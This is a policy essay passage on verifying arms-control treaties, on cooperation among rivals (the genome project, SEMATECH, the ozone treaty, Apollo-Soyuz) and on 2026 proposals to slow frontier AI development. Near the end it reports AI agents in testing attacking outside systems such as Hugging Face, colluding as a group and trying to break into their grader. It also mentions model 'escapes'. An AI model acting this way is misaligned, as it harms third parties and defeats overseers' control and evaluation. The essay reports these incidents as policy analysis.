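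Russia also seems to have kept a small secret supply. In March 2018, months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with the nerve agent Novichok. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denies involvement.

The chemical ban has been much easier to check than the biological one, but only somewhat easier to enforce. Inspectors could show that Syria was cheating, but they couldn't make other governments punish it.

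### Enough openness, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom agree to limit weapons when an arms race costs both of them so much. Fear of cheating is only part of the answer. A country could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere, but the difficulty is that they may also learn other things. In the theory, country A wants to prevent country B from arming in secret.

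1. A begins with its own spies and satellites. If these would catch B often enough, the two can make a deal without inspections. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 worked in this way, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide.
2. If A's own intelligence is too weak, B has to let inspectors in. They must see enough to make cheating a bad bet for B. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.
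3. Inspectors may also see things that would help A to attack B or win an arms race. If they see too much, A gains more by using this information than by keeping the deal. B will therefore accept only a limited amount of openness, which is the security requirement.
4. A deal is possible only if the least openness that satisfies A is no more than the most that is safe for B.

A simplified version of their formula shows what determines the transparency requirement. Let *λ* be the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds before anyone can react, and *τ* the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Success is worth *G* to B, trying costs *k*, and B loses *S*, the benefit of the deal, if A catches it or its new weapons become known. B keeps the deal if

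[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *S* is 10, *k* is 1, and B cannot safely allow inspections that raise the chance of detection above 30%.

| Chance that cheating succeeds (*λ*) | Gain from success (*G*) | Detection needed (*τ*) | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 11% | Yes |
| 10% | 60 | 44% | No |
| 20% | 30 | 38% | No |

If inspections revealed only whether B was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was. B could allow enough inspection for A to be certain to catch any cheating.

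In Iraq in the 1990s, UN inspectors looking for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes. The same office protected his life, and the United States, which was trying to overthrow him, had placed CIA agents in inspection teams. Iraq therefore obstructed inspectors even after it had suspended its programmes, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 if inspections had not threatened Saddam's security. That is hard to know, because some American leaders wanted him gone whatever weapons he had.

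### Does the theory fit the two bans?

The chemical convention fits Coe and Vaynman's theory well, though they did not test the theory on either convention. Governments could not rely on spies to tell a pesticide factory from a nerve gas factory, so they needed inspections. Inspectors at a pesticide factory might learn valuable trade secrets, but little that would help an enemy win a war. Negotiators could protect trade secrets by limiting what inspectors saw.

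The American objections to the biological protocol in 2001 also fit this explanation. Officials thought the proposed visits would do too little to expose cheats and would reveal too much about American defences. If both complaints were right, changing the number or length of visits could not have solved the problem.

It is harder to explain why governments signed the biological ban in 1972, when they had no good way to check it. Perhaps many of them saw little to gain from biological weapons. In the formula, if *G* is small enough, B will keep the deal even if A cannot detect an attempt. The United States had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones, so it gave them up before there was a treaty. The Soviet Union expected to gain more, and it cheated. CBW Events points out that biological weapons have spread less widely than many people feared, and gives the convention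 much of the credit.

Another limitation of the theory is that it assumes a country that detects cheating will punish it, whereas Russia protected Syria. If a cheat expects to keep the benefits of the deal, *S* is close to zero and better detection does very little to deter cheating.

Timing may also have helped, because negotiators completed the chemical convention just after the Cold War, when Russia was unusually open to foreign inspectors. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues, according to New Books Network's summary, that uncertainty from domestic political change can make arms control possible. But the biological protocol failed during the same period of relative goodwill, so better relations cannot be the whole explanation.

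### What made checking easier or harder

Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. They found that agreements almost always fail when the uses look alike and the technology is widely used. They put modern biotechnology in this "dead zone" and treat the biological convention as a flawed exception. Chemical weapons are also hard to tell from civilian products, but Vaynman and Volpe consider inspections manageable because armies use the weapons for so few purposes. They say much the same about the military role of biological weapons, so narrow military use alone cannot explain why the two bans turned out so differently, and more practical differences probably matter too.

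| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible facilities** | A large arsenal needs factories and guarded stores for many tonnes of poison | A vaccine plant can grow bacteria for weapons, and workers can sterilise the equipment afterwards |
| **Civilian uses** | Widespread, but the treaty can list the main ingredients and set limits by weight | Researchers need dangerous microbes to develop vaccines and treatments, so legality often depends on intent |
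| **Number of sites** | Several thousand industrial plants are open to routine inspection | Hospitals, universities, drug companies and food producers may all have suitable equipment |
| **Gain from a small violation** | A few grams can kill one person, but an army needs tonnes | A small sample can grow into a large stock within weeks, and some diseases spread by themselves |

The last difference may be the most important. If inspectors miss a few kilograms of a chemical weapon, no country gains a major military advantage, although that amount can still kill people in a town like Khan Shaykhun. A single freezer missed in a biological inspection could hold the cultures needed to grow an entire arsenal.

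Dando and Whitby (2025) think the biological convention will probably need declarations, visits and inspections like those of the chemical one. These could make a programme with dozens of sites, like the Soviet one, much harder to hide, though they might still miss a single laboratory. AI shares features with both kinds of weapon. A large data centre is as conspicuous as a chemical factory, but a stolen model is as easy to hide and reproduce as a sample of bacteria.

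## When did rivals in science and industry cooperate?

Rivals have agreed to limit weapons, and they have also shared valuable research. Competing laboratories pooled their data on human DNA, competing chipmakers ran a joint research centre, and the United States and the Soviet Union docked their spacecraft. Rival countries also agreed to stop making chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In each case the rivals still competed in some way, and someone had to keep them cooperating on the part they shared.

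### Daily data from the human genome

The Human Genome Project was a mostly public effort to read the whole sequence of human DNA. It began in 1990, was due to finish by 2005, and eventually included laboratories in six countries. Geneticists at the time were racing to find the genes behind diseases such as cystic fibrosis, and often hid data from one another even after publishing their results.

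In February 1996, about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of the human genome. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) recounts how the biologists John Sulston and Robert Waterston proposed that large laboratories put new sequence online every day, as the two had already done with the DNA of a small worm. American funders had previously given laboratories six months to release their data. Faster release would expose errors and stop two laboratories from sequencing the same stretch. It would also make it harder to patent genes whose function nobody understood, and keep large laboratories from exploiting the data before anyone else saw it.

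Laboratories still competed for grants and scientific credit. They could search the shared data for disease genes, and in the United States they could still patent a gene after working out what it did.

Some scientists disliked the rule. Maynard Olson, a leading geneticist, boycotted the meeting and said that laboratories needed more than a day to find out whether their machines were working properly. But the American National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing, and both made rapid release a condition of their grants. China's funders had to accept daily release before China could join in 1999. The project also let each laboratory reserve only about three times as much DNA as it had released the year before, so nobody could claim a large region and leave it unsequenced.

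Even this much leverage did not produce full compliance. In 1997 some laboratories were releasing data only once a quarter, for technical reasons.

### Celera and the joint announcement

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter set up a company, Celera, to sequence the human genome within three years and sell access to the data. He planned to publish the data every three months. When the public project objected that this broke the Bermuda rules, Venter answered that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*. The public funders could not make Celera follow the rules because it did not need their money. Celera could also download the public project's data and combine it with its own, while withholding its own.

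The public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and decided to release a rough draft first. Many observers credit Celera with this change, but the project might have sped up anyway, since Sulston and Waterston thought it could finish early even before Celera existed. The faster schedule also lowered quality somewhat, because the original plan was to publish a nearly perfect sequence. The public project made up for this by improving its draft until April 2003, two years after Celera had stopped.

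Talks about merging the Human Genome Project's work with that of Craig Venter's company, Celera, collapsed in early 2000 over who could use the data. Aristides Patrinos, an official at the US Department of Energy, then brought Venter together privately with Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part of the public project. On 26 June 2000 the two men joined President Clinton at the White House as he announced that both teams had produced a draft. Neither draft was complete, but the joint announcement let the two sides share the credit, so neither had to lose. They published their results in different journals in February 2001, and Celera kept its restrictions on the use of its data.

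### What Celera's restrictions cost

Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, measured how Celera's gene rights affected later research. From 2001, Celera held rights over 1,682 genes, about 6% of those now known, until the public project sequenced them too. Academics could study these genes freely, but a company that wanted to sell a product based on one had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, even though all the genes were expected to be public by 2003.

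Williams made three comparisons.

| Comparison | What Williams found |
|---|---|
| Celera's genes with others sequenced in 2001 | By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 scientific papers each, against 2.1 for the others. About 3% had led to a diagnostic test, against 5.4%. |
| The same genes before and after Celera's rights ended | Celera's rights reduced the number of papers by about 0.11 per gene per year, or 45% of the average. |
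| Celera's genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003 | Scientists soon published at the same rate on both groups, but knowledge of the second group stayed about a year behind. |

The first comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had already published about each gene, the effect shrank to between 20% and 30%. The third comparison is more convincing. Earlier research on a gene did not predict whether it would become public in 2002 or 2003, so the two groups were probably alike.

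These results compare Celera's restrictions with a world in which Celera sequenced the same genes and gave them away, so they do not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. Williams's figures give a rough total of 2,317 gene-years under restriction, assuming 1,047 genes spent one extra year restricted and 635 spent two. Bringing all 27,882 known genes forward by a month would have gained slightly more than that, and the restrictions slowed research without stopping it. So if every gene mattered equally and Celera sped up the project by even a month, the race probably did more good than the restrictions did harm. Williams suggests that paying Celera a fixed sum in return for open data might have been better still.

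### Chipmakers share a factory

In the 1980s Japanese companies were taking the semiconductor market from American ones. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled in a National Academies volume that Japanese plants produced two to three times as many wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) as American plants with the same equipment. In 1987 Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments and 11 other American companies formed SEMATECH to research manufacturing together. The Department of Defense paid just under half of SEMATECH's budget of about $200 million a year.

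SEMATECH's members shared methods of making chips but kept their designs to themselves, and the consortium's rules prevented it from designing or selling chips. Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and members lent the consortium about 220 technical staff. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* describes blind benchmarking, in which members pooled about 50 measures of factory performance. Each company could recognise its own figures but not anyone else's. One discovered that it paid more for electricity than any other member and got its supplier to lower the price.

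SEMATECH kept its members together mainly by letting them buy new equipment before outsiders could. Until 1991, a manufacturer that developed equipment with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Members also had to give two years' notice before leaving. SEMATECH turned away the Japanese company NEC and an American subsidiary of Hitachi, so cooperation among the American companies was partly a way to compete with Japan.

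### Did SEMATECH work?

A research consortium could raise its members' spending by committing them to research that each would rather leave to others, or lower it by keeping them from duplicating each other's experiments.

In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) tried to find out which effect was larger. Using data on 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993, they compared members' and non-members' research spending as a share of sales, allowing for lasting differences between companies and for industry-wide changes. Membership seemed to reduce members' research spending by about 1.4% of sales. In 1991 this came to about $300 million, or 9% of the industry's research spending.

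Their model shows how members could spend less without learning less. Suppose that 14 equal members each contribute 1% of their sales and the government matches every dollar. SEMATECH's budget is then 28% of one member's sales. Let *θ* be the amount of a member's own research that one dollar of SEMATECH's research can replace. The member can cut its own research by 28*θ*% of sales, and after paying its 1% contribution it saves

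28*θ* − 1

per cent of sales. A saving of 1.4% implies a *θ* of about 0.09. A dollar of joint research would replace only nine cents of a member's own research, but each member would get the benefit of 28 such dollars for every dollar it paid.

In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang found serious problems with these estimates. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making semiconductors, and the original paper had swapped two sets of results. When Flamm and Wang reanalyzed the same data, one estimate of the reduction fell from about one percentage point to almost zero, while another, which gave more weight to large companies, stayed at 1.5 points. After they added more companies and extended the data to 1998, the results still suggested that SEMATECH reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but the estimates were very uncertain.

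Irwin and Klenow had also argued that companies need no subsidy to share research when doing so saves them money. Flamm and Wang replied that lower spending does not rule out other benefits, such as ideas spreading to non-members, and that these benefits might justify a subsidy.

It is even harder to tell whether SEMATECH rescued the industry. American chipmakers recovered after 1987, and CSIS gives the consortium some of the credit. But over the same period the dollar fell, the United States made a trade agreement with Japan, and demand shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors, which American companies were better at making. SEMATECH also had expensive failures, including a $75 million investment in GCA, an American equipment maker that then closed. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that too much of the money was going to equipment companies.

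The best evidence in SEMATECH's favour is that its members kept paying after public funding ended in 1996, and contributed more than they had before. By 1999 it had become an international organisation, and foreign chipmakers had joined.

### Making it pay to protect the ozone layer

Refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams once relied on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The OECD points out that CFCs do the same damage wherever they are released. A country that stopped using them would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with everyone, so each country had some reason to let the others act.

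The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to cut their use of CFCs, and later amendments turned the cuts into a near-total ban. The protocol also banned members from trading in the controlled substances with non-members. From 1990 a fund paid poorer members for the extra cost of switching.

The economist Scott Barrett regards the Montreal Protocol as self-enforcing, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. As a hypothetical example, suppose giving up CFCs costs a country 5, and losing all its foreign trade in them would cost it 10. If half of its trading partners have joined and stopped trading CFCs with non-members, staying out also costs 5, so the country loses nothing by joining. If more than half have joined, it gains. A payment of 3 for joining reduces the net cost to 2, so only a fifth of its partners need to have joined.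 The trade ban thus turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and the payments make it easier to get the first countries to join.

India behaved much like the country in this example. It had planned to make and use more CFCs, but joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, after its potential export market had shrunk and members had offered to help pay for the switch to substitutes.

Barrett's theoretical work explains why the same method may fail elsewhere. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) found that, without outside enforcement, full cooperation may be unsustainable among three countries on one problem but sustainable among 200 on another. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change lacked effective ways to make countries join and comply, and Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubted that strong trade restrictions would be credible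 in a climate treaty. Refusing to trade in one group of chemicals costs members little, but almost everything countries trade takes energy to make.

For the richest countries, the ozone problem was also easier than a typical prisoner's dilemma. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. It estimated that the benefits would be well over $1 trillion even if the United States were the only country to cut CFCs.

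### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont, an American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and for years opposed limits on them. In 1986 it came out in favour of an international agreement. In early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify a complete phase-out. Later that month, after an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was declining over much of the world, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs.

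DuPont had business reasons as well as scientific ones to support an international limit on CFCs. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, while European companies had faced weaker limits, and DuPont did not want another law that applied only to American producers. It had also begun to develop substitutes, but these would cost more than CFCs, so customers had little reason to buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. An international limit would create a market for substitutes, in which DuPont's large laboratories would give it an advantage. CFCs also brought in only a small share of DuPont's revenue, so it had less to lose than a specialist producer.

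When countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, substitutes for many uses of CFCs were still years away. Producers needed only to expect that their research would give them something else to sell. They then competed to supply the replacements, while governments enforced the ban with customs checks and production limits. Smugglers still built a large black market in CFCs.

### The Moon race and after

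The United States and the Soviet Union both took risks to reach the Moon first. In January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed three American astronauts. In April the Soviet Union launched a cosmonaut in a new spacecraft, Soyuz, although every uncrewed test flight had gone wrong. He died when the spacecraft's parachute failed. Neither country flew another crew until October 1968. No agreement required this pause, and both countries kept working on their rockets in the meantime.

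The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated during the space race. According to NASA, they exchanged scientific data and signed two space treaties, in 1967 and 1968. The first, the Outer Space Treaty, banned nuclear weapons in orbit and barred any country from claiming the Moon. The second committed them to help astronauts in distress, and the Soviet Union offered help when an explosion crippled Apollo 13 in 1970.

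The Outer Space Treaty reduced what the winner of the Moon race could gain and what the loser had to fear, though it did not slow the race. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it when either might still have lost. After the first landing, the United States would have had less reason to give up a claim to the Moon.

Joint missions took longer to arrange. President Kennedy proposed a shared expedition to the Moon with the Soviet Union in a speech to the United Nations in 1963, but it never happened. RussianSpaceWeb's *Origin of the Apollo-Soyuz project* argues that rivalry ruled out such cooperation until the Moon race was effectively over in 1969. Serious talks began the next year. In July 1975 an American Apollo and a Soviet Soyuz docked in orbit and stayed joined for about two days.

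The timing fits the idea that rivals can work together only after someone has won the main prize, but relations between the superpowers also improved during those years. According to SpaceNews, President Nixon wanted a joint mission to help improve relations. He signed the agreement for it in May 1972, in the same week as the first treaty to limit missile defences. One case cannot show whether the end of the race or the improved relations mattered more. Khrushchev's son recalled decades later that his father had been coming round to a joint Moon mission when Kennedy was killed. If his memory was accurate, the race itself did not make cooperation impossible.

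Politics seems to have mattered a great deal to cooperation in space. The United States and the Soviet Union did not resume the Moon race after the Apollo-Soyuz flight in 1975, yet large joint missions stopped for about 20 years as relations worsened. American shuttles began docking with the Russian station Mir in 1995, and crews from both countries have lived on the International Space Station since 2000. Astronomy's *Apollo-Soyuz mission* reports that the 1975 flight gets some of the credit for this later cooperation. The collapse of the Soviet Union probably mattered more, since Russia needed money and the United States wanted to keep Russian rocket engineers from working for hostile states.

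The United States and Russia kept running the International Space Station together after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, partly because neither could easily run it alone. Russian modules and spacecraft provided most of the propulsion that kept it in orbit, while the American side supplied much of its electricity.

### Which of these were races?

The Moon landings and the later years of the genome project were races, because both had a prize for finishing first and the competitors gave up some safety or quality to win it. SEMATECH's members competed for customers, but they worked together mainly to share the cost of research. The ozone treaty also dealt with the shared cost of replacing CFCs, and no country could gain by being the first to damage the ozone layer.

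| Case | Prize for being first | What haste put at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | Scientific credit, patents and sales | Accuracy, which later work could restore |
| SEMATECH | Sales of better chips | Mostly the companies' own money |
| Ozone layer | None from using CFCs, though some from selling substitutes | Haste was not the problem; continued use of CFCs endangered everyone |
| Moon landings | National prestige | The lives of the crews |

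SEMATECH and the ozone treaty produced the fullest cooperation, but they are weaker guides to an AI race than the other cases. SEMATECH suggests that AI companies could share safety tests while keeping their models secret, subject to competition law. It is not evidence that they would slow down, because they could spend any money saved by sharing on developing more capable models.

Restricting trade in AI chips might work like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, since few countries can make the chips and nearly every developer needs them. But a ban puts less pressure on a country that can build up its own supply. A bigger difficulty is finding a substitute. A refrigerator works about as well without CFCs, but a company that gives up its most capable model may have nothing as useful to sell. The closest equivalent to DuPont would be a developer that could make powerful AI safe at extra cost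 and wanted a law requiring its rivals to do the same.

The two real races offer narrower lessons. The genome project's rules held while laboratories depended on the same two funders, but did not bind the first serious competitor with its own money. Private investors supply much of the money for frontier AI, so no funder has that kind of control. The Outer Space Treaty is more encouraging, because rivals who would not stop racing still agreed to limit what the winner could do. Governments could similarly promise, before anyone is far ahead, not to use advanced AI to seize territory or disable another country's defences. That promise would be harder to trust than the one about the Moon, which a country would have gained little practical benefit from breaking.

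In the races to sequence the human genome and land on the Moon, the winner's haste could not have killed the loser. A poor draft of the genome harmed nobody, and a failed Moon landing would have killed only the crew. Neither side therefore had the strongest reason to make its rival slow down, so these cases cannot show whether that reason would have been enough to make them cooperate.

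## Can AI companies compete and still slow down together?

Unlike the genome laboratories, AI companies have no common funder to hold them together, and no treaty limits how fast they can work. Some of their leaders have hoped that competition itself would make AI safer. In 2026 many employees, and then several chief executives, concluded that companies also needed to slow down.

### Competing on safety

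Anthropic's strategy depends on what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a precaution is practical and rivals then adopt it because job candidates, customers or journalists expect them to. Amodei says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. His fullest account of the idea is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

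Amodei's main example is hiring. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may exaggerate how much they care about a practice in order to fit in. Amodei does not name the practices or the companies, so outsiders cannot check how often this works.

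Published safety frameworks are better evidence. In September 2023 Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the tests and safeguards the company will use as its models become more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within nine months. According to Anthropic, more than 16 companies had committed to following such frameworks by the Paris AI summit in February 2025. But the British government had asked companies for safety policies before its 2023 summit, and many of the later commitments came at a summit in Seoul. Competition may have helped the practice spread, but governments also pushed for it.

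Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A company has more influence over its rivals if it is ahead of them, but getting ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore draws other companies into two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. Both men think rivals copy Anthropic, but they disagree about whether its practices will be enough. Mowshowitz thinks the practices are far from good enough, which makes the two races a bad trade, while Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks very small.

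### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Competition has also weakened safety practices. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, published in the Financial Times in April 2025, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, and one said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months in. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automated tests can save time, but they may miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

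Some frameworks openly allow for this kind of pressure. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework that same month, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards." Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework sets a broader condition, under which the company's adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols."

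These clauses have a reasonable purpose. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons, a company protects few people by withholding a similar one. OpenAI also requires itself to confirm that the danger has changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

But a series of small adjustments could still lower standards a long way. Suppose company A has a safeguard level of 10, B has 9 and C has 8, and then C drops to 3. B could drop to 4 and A to 5, and each would still be more careful than the company it was responding to, but the least careful developer would have set the standard for everyone. This could happen even if A and B preferred the old levels, as in the assurance game.

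Anthropic weakened its main promise in February 2026. Its original policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. Time reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development only if its leaders thought both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that promises by one company made little sense while competitors were moving so fast. Anthropic had done the most to promote the race to the top, but it had decided that setting an example was not enough reason to stop alone.

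### "Pacing the Frontier"

In June 2026, Anthropic's research institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, where AI systems design their own successors with less and less human help. The essay raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that each company could verify.

On 28 July, employees of several competing companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international framework and to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case this became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask their employers to slow down immediately.

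*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on the first day, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Willison later counted 1,324, including one from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Senior executives were therefore asking for a way to restrain their own companies. The day after the statement appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow down. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), many AI leaders thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but no company felt able to go first.

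Security incidents that summer made the case more urgent. In the most serious one, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents being tested attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which had nothing to do with their task. Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group, and the agents also tried to break into the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was small.

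Amodei fears that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months, and says every company should act as if the incident had been its own. Anthropic has had similar but milder incidents. Congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) cited the escapes by both companies' models as a reason to support the employees' statement and make safety rules compulsory. The incident is strong evidence that developers can lose control of their agents. Amodei's timetable is much less certain because it depends on how fast capabilities and defences improve.

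### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about how a dangerous system might behave. Researchers can now study deception and cheating in the models themselves, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but spend more time making them safe, and outsiders would check that they had done so.

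| Step | What it involves | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts work inside each company with access like an employee's, check that it keeps its promises and report incidents | Anthropic, by its own promise |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help | Nobody yet |
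| Global coordination | Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones | Nobody yet |

The first step would let companies verify one another's promises if they later agreed to slow down, though it does not itself slow anyone down. Such verification could ease the problem of hidden capabilities in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

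*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) recounts that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the essay within hours. Parekh (2026), who writes the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, adds Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, disagreed. Nvidia sells the chips the others use to train their models.

The executives gave up nothing by making these endorsements, which didn't commit their companies to anything. Even a chief executive who planned to race anyway would have had good reasons to sound cooperative.

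President Trump refused to support a slowdown, and Parekh writes that Washington called the idea a hoax. The refusal mattered because two of Amodei's three steps depend on the American government. In response to the fear of losing to China, Amodei argues that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing.

### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, accepts that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he asks why competing companies should decide how to restrain themselves. Anthropic was winning the race, by his account, and was about to sell shares to the public while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf observes that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay the sale.

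Karpf also criticises the comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors governments place inside banks. Bankers listen to supervisors because the government can punish them. An evaluator invited by the company can report a problem but cannot make the company fix it.

The companies say they agree that they should not make this decision. In a blueprint for federal law, OpenAI writes that decisions about the pace of AI should come from democratic processes and not from "any one lab, company, or special interest group". In November, Amodei outlined a law that would answer much of Karpf's objection by letting government agencies or licensed outside testers block the release of a dangerous model, and even its training. The companies will continue to set the pace until Congress passes such a law.

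Another objection, made by the investor Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow, is that a slowdown would protect the companies already in front. Trent calls "frontier" a word that "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". Leading companies could keep earning money from existing models while spending less on new ones, and newcomers might struggle to pay for the required tests. Amodei's assurance that pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage" could make critics more suspicious.

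How far this is true depends on what kind of limit a government chooses. Suppose a leader's models score 100 on some scale and a pursuer's score 90. If a rule lets each company gain ten points a year, the leader will be at 110 next year and the pursuer at 100, so the pursuer will never catch up. If the rule instead stops everyone at 110 until safety improves, both can reach 110 and the lead disappears. Amodei's November proposal includes thresholds of the second kind. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most start-ups, but a well-funded newcomer would still have to bear the full cost of complying just as it became a serious competitor.

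### What antitrust law allows

Even companies that sincerely want to slow down may break the law by agreeing to do it together. Felstead warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent the kind of pause Anthropic had raised. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those between competitors to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Companies that violate the act can owe three times the damage they caused, and executives who fix prices can go to prison.

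| What competitors do | Likely position in American law |
|---|---|
| One company slows down by its own decision | Legal |
| Others see this and independently decide to slow too | Legal, if there is no agreement between them |
| They jointly ask Congress for a speed limit | Legal, because the law protects joint lobbying |
| They share safety research or warnings about attacks | Usually legal, if they keep prices and product plans out of it |
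| They agree on a minimum safety test | Usually judged by the rule of reason |
| They agree to delay models or cap capabilities | At serious risk, because it resembles an agreement to limit output |
| They all obey a speed limit set by federal law | Legal |

An agreement between competitors may be illegal even if it is meant to improve safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies could argue that their case is different because a short delay for testing produces better products, a benefit that courts can consider under the rule of reason. An open-ended agreement to make less capable models would be much harder to defend.

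The second row of the table describes the kind of pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which needs no contract. Real companies could legally do the same by watching and copying one another, but they would have to be careful about what they said. The Federal Trade Commission has treated a public or private offer of the form "we will hold back if you do" as an illegal invitation to collude, even when nobody accepted it.

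Antitrust law can also protect safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduces exhaust pollution, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. If Congress gave AI companies a broad exemption, they could use it to agree on weaker safeguards as well as slower development.

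David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, rejected the idea of antitrust protection for the companies. People who usually disagree with the administration also opposed it. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and argue that companies can hold properly structured safety talks without one. They are probably right about sharing research, and a 1984 law that limits damages against registered research ventures like SEMATECH is a precedent. Their argument is weaker for a limit on the speed of development. A narrow exemption that requires officials to be present and has an expiry date might meet both concerns, though a direct legal limit would make an exemption unnecessary.

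### Anthropic slows down alone

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. It would use the time to protect the models better against theft and to improve their alignment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports several other changes:

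- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.
- It had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was now moving more than 100 others.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Safety researchers can use it immediately.

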